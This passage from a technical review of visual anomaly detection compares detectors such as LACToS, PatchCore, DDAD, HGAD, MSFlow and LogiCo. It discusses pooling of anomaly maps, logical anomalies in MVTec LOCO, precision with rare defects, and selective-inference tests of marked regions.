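Hong and colleagues argue that detectors designed for industrial images often fail on other kinds of images because the normal examples vary more. They tested this with simple images containing one shape in each quadrant. In normal images, the upper-right shape was always a circle. The other three shapes came from a set of two at the easiest level and five at the hardest. In abnormal images, a square replaced the upper-right circle, so a square was abnormal there but could be normal in the other quadrants.

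The experiment compared LACToS with PatchCore and DDAD, a diffusion method that reconstructs an image and measures how its pixels and features change. When thresholds were set to detect 95% of the abnormal square, PatchCore and DDAD flagged more normal pixels as the number of permitted shapes rose. LACToS, using 20 denoised versions, flagged very few normal pixels, however many shapes were permitted. The experiment supports the argument well because the anomaly stayed the same while the normal images became more varied.

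In a second experiment, normal squares in the other quadrants fell from 50% of the shapes to 10%. LACToS was better than DDAD at separating these rare but normal squares from the abnormal one. However, because LACToS tolerates rare patterns, it may also learn to accept the defect that a user wants to find if a few training images contain it.

#### Flows trained on many products

Variety in the training data also affects likelihoods. In *Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained flows on all 15 MVTec AD categories together. CFLOW-AD had an image-level AUROC of 0.890 and FastFlow 0.918, both well below their results with a separate model for each category. On 40 categories from four datasets, the two fell to 0.557 and 0.572, barely better than guessing.

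During FastFlow's training, the loss kept falling while detection became much worse, and the likelihoods of normal and abnormal features overlapped heavily. Yao, Li and colleagues attribute this to the flow mapping every category to the same Gaussian, which encourages it to ignore the differences between categories. Their calculation for a single coupling layer is less convincing, because it has the layer shrink all features towards zero, which the log-determinant penalises.

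HGAD addresses this by giving each category its own centres in latent space. With the same architecture as CFLOW-AD, it reached an AUROC of 0.984 on MVTec AD and 0.935 on the 40 categories. In an ablation on MVTec AD, replacing the single centre with several fixed ones raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.931. Learning the centres, along with further changes, accounted for the rest of the gain. These results support the HGAD paper's explanation, although HGAD also uses the category label of every training image.

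Some newer detectors lose little accuracy when they learn many products together. *INP-Former++* (2025) describes one that uses prototypes of normal features. Training a single model on 57 categories, instead of one model per dataset, lowered its pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD only from 0.987 to 0.985.

Variety between products is also easier to handle in principle than the variety in the shape experiment. Once a model identifies a bottle from the area around the missing region, only bottle parts are plausible there. In the shape experiment, the quadrants were independent, so when the fourth shape could vary, the other three gave no information about it.

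### CT scans, faces and baggage

Hong and colleagues then compared LACToS with six industrial detectors on three kinds of image:

- CT slices from healthy patients, with 100 unaltered test slices and 100 containing synthetic liver tumours.
- Portraits of ordinary people, with 50 normal test images and 50 film or television characters who had scars, implants or other unusual features.
- X-ray images of baggage, with 72 normal test images and 72 containing scissors.

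The table gives pixel-level results. In each row, the column for the other four detectors shows the best value among SimpleNet, SuperSimpleNet, EfficientAD and GLASS.

| Images | Measure | PatchCore | DDAD | Best of the other four | LACToS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | AUROC | 0.930 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.962 |
| CT scans | Average precision | 0.059 | 0.316 | 0.041 | 0.432 |
| CT scans | AUPRO | 0.681 | 0.868 | 0.553 | 0.876 |
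| Faces | AUROC | 0.849 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| Faces | Average precision | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Faces | AUPRO | 0.409 | 0.308 | 0.405 | 0.532 |
| Baggage | AUROC | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| Baggage | Average precision | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.057 |
| Baggage | AUPRO | 0.814 | 0.518 | 0.659 | 0.818 |

LACToS is best in seven of the nine rows, but several margins are tiny. DDAD has the highest AUROC on CT scans, and PatchCore has the highest on baggage. LACToS's clearest advantages are in average precision on CT scans and AUPRO on faces. Average precision is still low on faces and baggage, which matters for practical use.

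PatchCore's results on baggage suggest that variety is not the main cause of failure. The contents of suitcases vary greatly, yet PatchCore does almost as well as LACToS without modelling a region's surroundings. Scissors have a distinctive shape, so they may be easier to recognise out of context than tumours are.

Taking more samples helps LACToS more than it helps DDAD. On CT scans, going from one denoised version to 20 raised LACToS's average precision from 0.254 to 0.434, while averaging 20 reconstructions raised DDAD's only from 0.316 to 0.349. This suggests that the distribution of possible reconstructions contains information that is lost when they are averaged. But averaging just five reconstructions also raised DDAD's AUPRO on CT scans to 0.883, above LACToS's 0.876.

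The settings also affect the comparison. Hong and colleagues chose LACToS's settings for each dataset on 20 of the test images, then evaluated it on the full test set. For faces, those 20 images are a fifth of the test set. They tuned PatchCore, EfficientAD and DDAD on the same images but used default settings for the other three detectors. LACToS's average precision on CT scans ranged from 0.127 with 10 pixels per superpixel to 0.432 with 100, although they describe it as mostly stable across superpixel sizes. On faces, 20 pixels per superpixel worked best.

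#### Industrial defects

LACToS is less suited to factory parts. EfficientAD, which compares the features of several networks, had a higher AUPRO than LACToS on the MVTec AD categories carpet, grid, leather, tile, wood, bottle, cable and capsule. The gap ranged from 0.021 on grid to 0.241 on wood, where LACToS scored 0.680. However, LACToS had the highest average precision of the seven detectors on leather, at 0.634.

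The order is reversed on CT scans. EfficientAD's AUPRO averages 0.943 over all MVTec AD categories but is only 0.251 on the synthetic tumours. Hong and colleagues point out that a crack is abnormal wherever it occurs, so a detector can find it without modelling its surroundings. LACToS needs several runs of a diffusion model for each image, so it is much slower than PatchCore.

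## From a region map to a decision about the image

To accept or reject an image, the detector must reduce its map of abnormal regions to a single number, a step known as pooling, and compare that number with a threshold. Different pooling rules catch different anomalies, so when a map-based detector outperforms a whole-image likelihood, some of the improvement may come from the pooling rule.

### One extreme pixel or a thousand slightly unusual ones

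Take an image of 1,000 pixels whose normal values are independent standard Gaussians. Apart from a constant, its negative log-likelihood is half the sum of the squared pixel values:

−log p(x) = ½ Σⱼ xⱼ²

A whole-image likelihood therefore pools by adding. A map-based detector might instead use the largest absolute value, max |xⱼ|. Suppose each rule's threshold gives false alarms on 1% of normal images. The sum of squares averages 1,000 on normal images, with a standard deviation of √2000 ≈ 44.7, and its threshold is about 1,107. The threshold for the maximum is about 4.42, which any one normal pixel exceeds about once in 100,000 images.

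| Anomaly | Average shift of the sum | Caught by the sum | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel has the value 5 | 0.54 standard deviations | 3.4% | 100% |
| One pixel has 5 added to its normal value | 0.56 standard deviations | 4% | 72% |
| Every pixel is 1.1 times its normal value | 4.7 standard deviations | 97% | 5.8% |

A pixel with value 5 adds 25 to the sum of squares, while a normal pixel adds 1 on average. That difference of 24 is well within the ordinary variation between images. Scaling every pixel by 1.1 increases every square by 21%, which adds about 210 to the sum, but it raises the largest value in a typical image only from 3.4 to 3.7.

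A detector can also use both rules and flag an image when either one does. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the combined rate cannot exceed 1%. The threshold for the maximum rises to about 4.57, which still catches the pixel at 5, and the sum still catches about 96% of the scaled images.

Statisticians have studied the same choice as a problem of sparse and dense signals. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) considers p noisy measurements, a few of which have a mean of size A instead of zero. A test based on the sum of squares can reliably detect a single shifted measurement only if A is at least about p^(1/4), while for a test based on the maximum, about √(2 log p) is enough. These thresholds are 5.6 and 3.7 for 1,000 pixels, and 16 and 4.7 for a 256×256 image, so the sum's disadvantage grows with image size.

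Whether the sum or the maximum is the better test depends on how many of the p measurements shift. For large p, the sum is close to the best possible test when at least √p measurements shift, and the maximum is close to the best when at most p^(1/4) shift. In a 256×256 image, these limits are 256 and 16 pixels. In between, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend "higher criticism", which counts the values above each possible threshold and finds the threshold where the count is the most standard deviations above its expected value. For example, among 1,000 pixels with standard normal values, about 2.7 should exceed 3 in absolute value. If 12 do, the excess is 5.7 standard deviations, even if none of the 12 is extreme on its own.

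By this standard, the 625-pixel tumour from the earlier CT example is a dense signal. If it raised every pixel it covers by one standard deviation, the sum would detect it 27% of the time and the maximum less than 2%. But neither rule uses the fact that the tumour's pixels are next to each other. The average over the right 25×25 window would be 25 of its own standard deviations above normal, and a threshold of about 5.2 standard deviations would control false alarms over all 53,824 possible windows.

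The values in real maps are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the threshold has to be set using held-out normal images. Maps built from network features already have some of the advantage of windows because each value summarises a patch, so their maximum is closer to a maximum over windows than to one over single pixels.

### Pooling the same map in different ways

Most industrial detectors, including U-Flow, score an image by the maximum of its map. *Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that an image is defined as abnormal if any pixel in it is. *Unsupervised Learning of Multi-level Structures for Anomaly Detection* (2021) argues that a slightly corrupted normal image can then cause a false alarm, and uses the average instead. *Q-Former Autoencoder* (2025), a medical detector, averages the maximums of several maps.

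*MSFlow* (2023) shows the size of the effect most clearly. It trained a flow on Wide-ResNet-50 features and varied only the pooling. Averaging the highest 3% of map values gave an image-level AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec AD, and the AUROC stayed above 0.992 for any share from 1% to 10%. Averaging the entire map lowered it to 0.865. According to *MSFlow*, only defective areas have high values in its maps, so the normal areas pull the mean down when the defect is small.

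This is weaker evidence against whole-image scores than it looks, because the mean of an MSFlow map is not the flow's log-likelihood. Like CFLOW-AD, MSFlow converts log-densities to densities, so extremely unusual locations count hardly more than unusual ones, whereas in a log-likelihood they would count for much more. Averaging also does not always fail, since CS-Flow, which Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues built after DifferNet, pools by the mean and reaches 0.987.

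MSFlow also works better with different maps for detection and localisation. It computes a density map at each of three scales. Multiplying the maps gave an image-level AUROC of 0.997, against 0.994 for adding them, but adding gave a higher pixel-level AUROC, 0.988 against 0.983. Multiplication suppresses noise that appears at only one scale, but it also removes some of the detail that helps locate a defect.

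*StructCore* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the maps of a PatchCore-style detector unchanged but scores the image using more than their maximum. It measures each map's standard deviation, the mean of its highest 1% of values, and its roughness, which is the average difference between neighbouring values. It standardises each number against normal training images, computes how far the three together lie from their normal values, and adds this distance to the maximum. As in a typicality test, the distance also grows when a map is unusually flat.

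On MVTec AD, this raised the image-level AUROC from 0.987 to 0.996 without changing the maps or their pixel-level scores. The standard deviation alone accounted for most of the gain. Part of the improvement seems to compensate for a small memory of normal features. When the detector stored 1% of the normal feature vectors, the addition raised the AUROC for pills from 0.937 to 0.991, but with 10% stored, the maximum alone reached 0.994 and the addition lowered it to 0.992. Also with 10% stored, the addition lowered the AUROC for one type of macaroni in VisA from 0.947 to 0.931.

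The maximum is therefore a reasonable default, and small changes to it make little difference. *Hyper-FSAD* (2026) describes a detector that needs only a few normal images. With a single normal image, the maximum scored 0.963 and the mean of the top 1% scored 0.965. Averaging a fixed number of patches (the top ten) did worse, probably because defects vary in size.

### When every part is normal

No pooling rule can detect an abnormal image if every region in its map scores low. If every normal image shows exactly one black circle, an image with two circles is abnormal, but each circle looks normal on its own. MVTec LOCO, a dataset of 3,644 images in five categories, tests for logical anomalies like this one alongside structural defects. In one category, a normal bag of screws contains two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short one. A bag with two long screws and no short one is abnormal,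 although every part in it is intact. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes these anomalies as breaking rules about the presence, number, position or combination of parts.

MVTec AD hardly tests this ability, because only 37 of its 1,258 abnormal test images break such a rule. PatchCore has an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD, but on MVTec LOCO *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) reports an average of 0.756 for it, and *CCAD* (2025) reports 0.654. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, since these two averages differ by about 0.10 for the same method.

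Localisation needs a different measure as well. If a pushpin is missing from its compartment, the reference mask covers the whole compartment, since the pin could have been anywhere in it. Saturated per-region overlap (sPRO) gives full credit once a detector marks an area sᵢ that is large enough, here the size of one pin:

sPRO = (1/m) Σᵢ min(|Aᵢ ∩ P| / sᵢ, 1)

P is the set of marked pixels, and Aᵢ is the mask of the i-th of m anomalies. As with AUPRO, the final score is the area under a curve, here up to a false positive rate of 5%.

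In work on this dataset, "global" usually describes how much of the image a network uses, not whether it returns one number. GCAD, which was introduced with the dataset, combines a network that processes small patches with one that compresses the whole image through a narrow bottleneck, and both produce maps. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, 2024) uses an autoencoder for the same purpose. SALAD, CSAD and PSAD also divide the image into components such as screws and washers, and PSAD requires labelled examples of them. Dinomaly reconstructs patch features and does not treat logical anomalies separately. f-AnoGAN is an older generative model that reconstructs the whole image.

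The table gives f-AnoGAN's results as listed in *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026), and the other results from the LogiCo paper:

| Detector | AUROC, logical | AUROC, structural | sPRO, logical | sPRO, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.659 | 0.627 | 0.460 | 0.209 |
| Dinomaly | 0.737 | 0.930 | 0.458 | 0.837 |
| GCAD | 0.860 | 0.806 | 0.711 | 0.692 |
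| EfficientAD | 0.868 | 0.947 | – | – |
| SALAD | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.574 | 0.692 |
| CSAD | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.655 | 0.756 |
| PSAD | 0.977 | 0.913 | – | – |
| LogiCo | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.636 | 0.822 |

Dinomaly is excellent at detecting structural defects but weak at detecting logical ones, even though its transformer features already mix in information from the rest of the image, so having that information is evidently not enough. Modelling the whole image is not enough either, since f-AnoGAN does poorly on both kinds of anomaly. DDAD, a more recent generative model and the diffusion method that Hong and colleagues compared with LACToS, does better. *CCAD* lists an average image-level AUROC of 0.886 for DDAD. DDAD's pixel-level AUROC was only 0.678, but that measure penalises a detector for not filling the entire mask.

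#### How LogiCo works

LogiCo uses text prompts to label each image patch with the name of a component, such as "orange", and replaces the patch's features with the average for that component. This removes texture but keeps the layout. During training, LogiCo deletes, swaps, duplicates or partly erases components, and a network learns to restore the original features. At test time, the difference between the restored and actual features gives a map of logical anomalies. A second network reconstructs the detailed features to find structural defects, and a third checks the component labels for wrong numbers of parts. LogiCo standardises the three maps, combines them by taking the highest value at each position, and uses the maximum of the combined map as the image score.

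Zhang and colleagues tested each network separately on the same images:

| Networks used | AUROC, logical | AUROC, structural |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.909 | 0.846 |
| Detailed features | 0.753 | 0.949 |
| Component labels | 0.856 | 0.612 |
| All three | 0.965 | 0.960 |

All four versions use the maximum, so a map can reveal logical anomalies without a whole-image score if its values depend on how the parts are arranged. This is consistent with the earlier argument for scoring a region given its surroundings. But the networks also differ in what they are trained on. LogiCo depends on the artificial deletions and duplications, which resemble the rule violations in the test set. Its logical AUROC fell to 0.857 when deletions were the only artificial changes used in training.

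Detection can also improve while localisation gets worse. Adding the network that inspects component labels to the other two raised the logical AUROC from 0.901 to 0.965 but lowered the logical sPRO from 0.681 to 0.636. This network can detect that a bag contains the wrong number of washers without being able to locate the fault.

Counting remains difficult for methods that do not learn the parts. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports a logical AUROC of 0.994 on breakfast boxes but 0.772 on screw bags, which contain many small, similar parts. On the same bags, GCAD scored 0.560, and PSAD, which uses labelled parts, scored 0.993. *EviRef* (2026) keeps a separate memory of normal images for each kind of rule, and finds that each type of anomaly shows up mainly in comparisons with the memory for the rule it breaks.

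Some detectors handle these cases with a score for the whole image instead of a map. *PUAD* supplements EfficientAD's map with a Gaussian model of features from the entire image. This model ignores where the parts are and returns only an image score. The likelihood of a flow or a PixelCNN is a joint density of all the pixels, so in principle it covers the arrangement of parts. But short-range prediction dominates this likelihood, so an extra washer may change it less than a difference in lighting does.

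### Rare pixels and precision

As the earlier example for brain scans showed, a map can find most abnormal pixels and still flag mostly normal ones. If a share π of pixels is abnormal, and a detector flags a fraction d of the abnormal pixels and a fraction f of the normal ones, its precision is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 0.5% of pixels are abnormal, and the detector flags 90% of them along with 5% of the normal pixels. Its precision is only 8.3%. To reach 50% precision with the same detection rate, it could flag at most 0.45% of normal pixels.

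This detector does well by the usual measure. If the scores of normal and abnormal pixels were both Gaussian with equal spread, its pixel-level AUROC would be about 0.98, much like those of CFLOW-AD and its successors on MVTec AD. LACToS showed the same contrast on baggage scans, with a high AUROC but a low average precision. AUROC gives the abnormal pixels as a group the same weight as the normal ones, however rare the abnormal pixels are.

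The threshold for marking pixels can't also be used to reject images. At a per-pixel false positive rate of 5%, the detector marks about 3,300 pixels in an average normal image of 256×256, so rejecting every image with a marked pixel would reject nearly all normal images.

The same arithmetic applies to whole images. Suppose a detector catches 90% of defective parts and rejects 1% of intact ones. If one part in 200 is defective, only 31% of the rejected parts have a defect. In the MVTec AD test set, where 73% of images are abnormal, 99.6% of the rejected images would show a defect. High precision on this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many good parts a factory would throw away.

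### Testing a region chosen because it looks abnormal

A doctor may also want to know whether a marked region could have arisen by chance. An ordinary significance test gives the wrong answer, because the detector picked the region for its extreme values. In the example of 1,000 normal pixels, half of images have a pixel whose absolute value is at least 3.39. An ordinary test, which treats the pixel as if it had been chosen in advance, gives it a p-value below 0.001.

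The remedy is to compare the result only with other results that would have led to the same choice. Suppose a detector tests a pixel only when its value exceeds 3. For a pixel at 3.3, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0005. But among normal pixels that exceed 3, 36% also exceed 3.3, so the corrected p-value is 0.36. For a pixel at 5, the corrected value is 0.0002, which is still strong evidence.

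*Statistical Test for Anomaly Detections by Variational Auto-Encoders* (Miwa, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea, known as selective inference, to VAEs. The detector marks the region A of pixels whose reconstruction error |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| reaches a threshold. The paper models the image as an unknown true signal plus Gaussian noise, and estimates the noise covariance from separate normal images. The test statistic T is the average brightness inside A minus the average outside it. The null hypothesis is that the true signal has the same average inside and outside A.

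If the region did not depend on the image, T would have a Gaussian distribution under the null hypothesis. The selective p-value adds a condition:

p = P(|T(X)| ≥ |T(x)| given A_X = A_x and Q_X = Q_x)

Here x is the observed image, X is a random image under the null hypothesis, and Q is the part of the image that is independent of T. The calculation has three steps:

1. Hold Q fixed and vary T, which moves the image along a straight line through the space of images.
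2. Find the stretches of the line on which the VAE would mark exactly the same region. A network with ReLU activations is linear on each of many pieces, so the ends of these stretches can be calculated exactly.
3. Cut the Gaussian distribution of T down to these stretches and compute the p-value from what is left.

Miwa and colleagues generated 1,000 images of pure noise at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At a significance level of 5%, the ordinary test gave too many false positives, while the selective test and a Bonferroni correction both stayed at the intended rate. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of regions the detector could have marked, which is 2²⁵⁶ for an image of 256 pixels, so it misses many real anomalies. U-Flow uses a similar multiplication but counts only connected regions. In simulations with anomalies, the selective test detected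 more of them than the other valid tests.

On a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.668. On a scan with a tumour, both were 0.000. The paper shows several more examples with the same pattern but gives no error rates for the full set of 939 scans with tumours and 941 without.

The null hypothesis also limits the test, because the comparison is with the rest of the same image, not with the same region in healthy people. Some healthy structures are brighter than their surroundings, and if the VAE reconstructs one badly, the test can correctly report a difference in brightness where there is no disease. Miwa and colleagues' method allows other linear comparisons, so one could instead test the region against its expected brightness in healthy scans. The method also needs a network that is piecewise linear or close to it, and it takes more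 computation as the network grows.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To test whether region scores detect abnormal images better than whole-image scores, an experiment should compute both from the same trained model. This is possible with flows because the region likelihoods of Cao, Lu and colleagues add up to the log-likelihood of the whole input, so one run gives both the total and the most unusual region. If each region's value is standardised against normal images, the total needs a comparable correction, such as a typicality test. Otherwise the region score might perform better only because it avoids the likelihood paradox.

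Both scores should be tested on the same images, with anomalies of several kinds and sizes, because the 1,000-pixel example shows that either rule can far outperform the other, depending on the anomaly. They should also be compared at the same false alarm rate, with thresholds set on normal images that were not used to train the model or choose its settings. AUROC is a poor substitute for the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. With one pixel at 5, the sum's AUROC of about 0.65 suggests a weak but useful detector, but the sum catches only 3.4% of the abnormal images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

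MVTec AD is too small to measure low false-alarm rates within a category. It has 467 normal test images in 15 categories, or about 31 per category, so a single false alarm is a rate of about 3%. Chae and colleagues set thresholds at the 99.5% quantile of the scores of normal training images, but their detector's memory comes from the same images. New normal images are therefore likely to score higher, and more than 0.5% of them are likely to cause false alarms.

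Existing studies meet some of these conditions. *Making the Flow Glow* held the flow, features and false alarm rate constant in its whole-image test, but its abnormal images came from entirely different datasets, and it averaged the gradients over all pixels. Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of locating lesions with the same diffusion model, but did not test whether either could separate scans with lesions from scans without them. Chae and colleagues held the maps and images constant, but did not include a likelihood.

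*MSFlow* comes closest, because it changes only how it pools a single flow's output. However, it doesn't compare the pooling methods at a fixed false alarm rate, and it chose the share of pixels that worked best on the test images. It also omits a whole-image likelihood score, which would require no new training because the flow already computes the log-densities and log-determinant that make up the likelihood.
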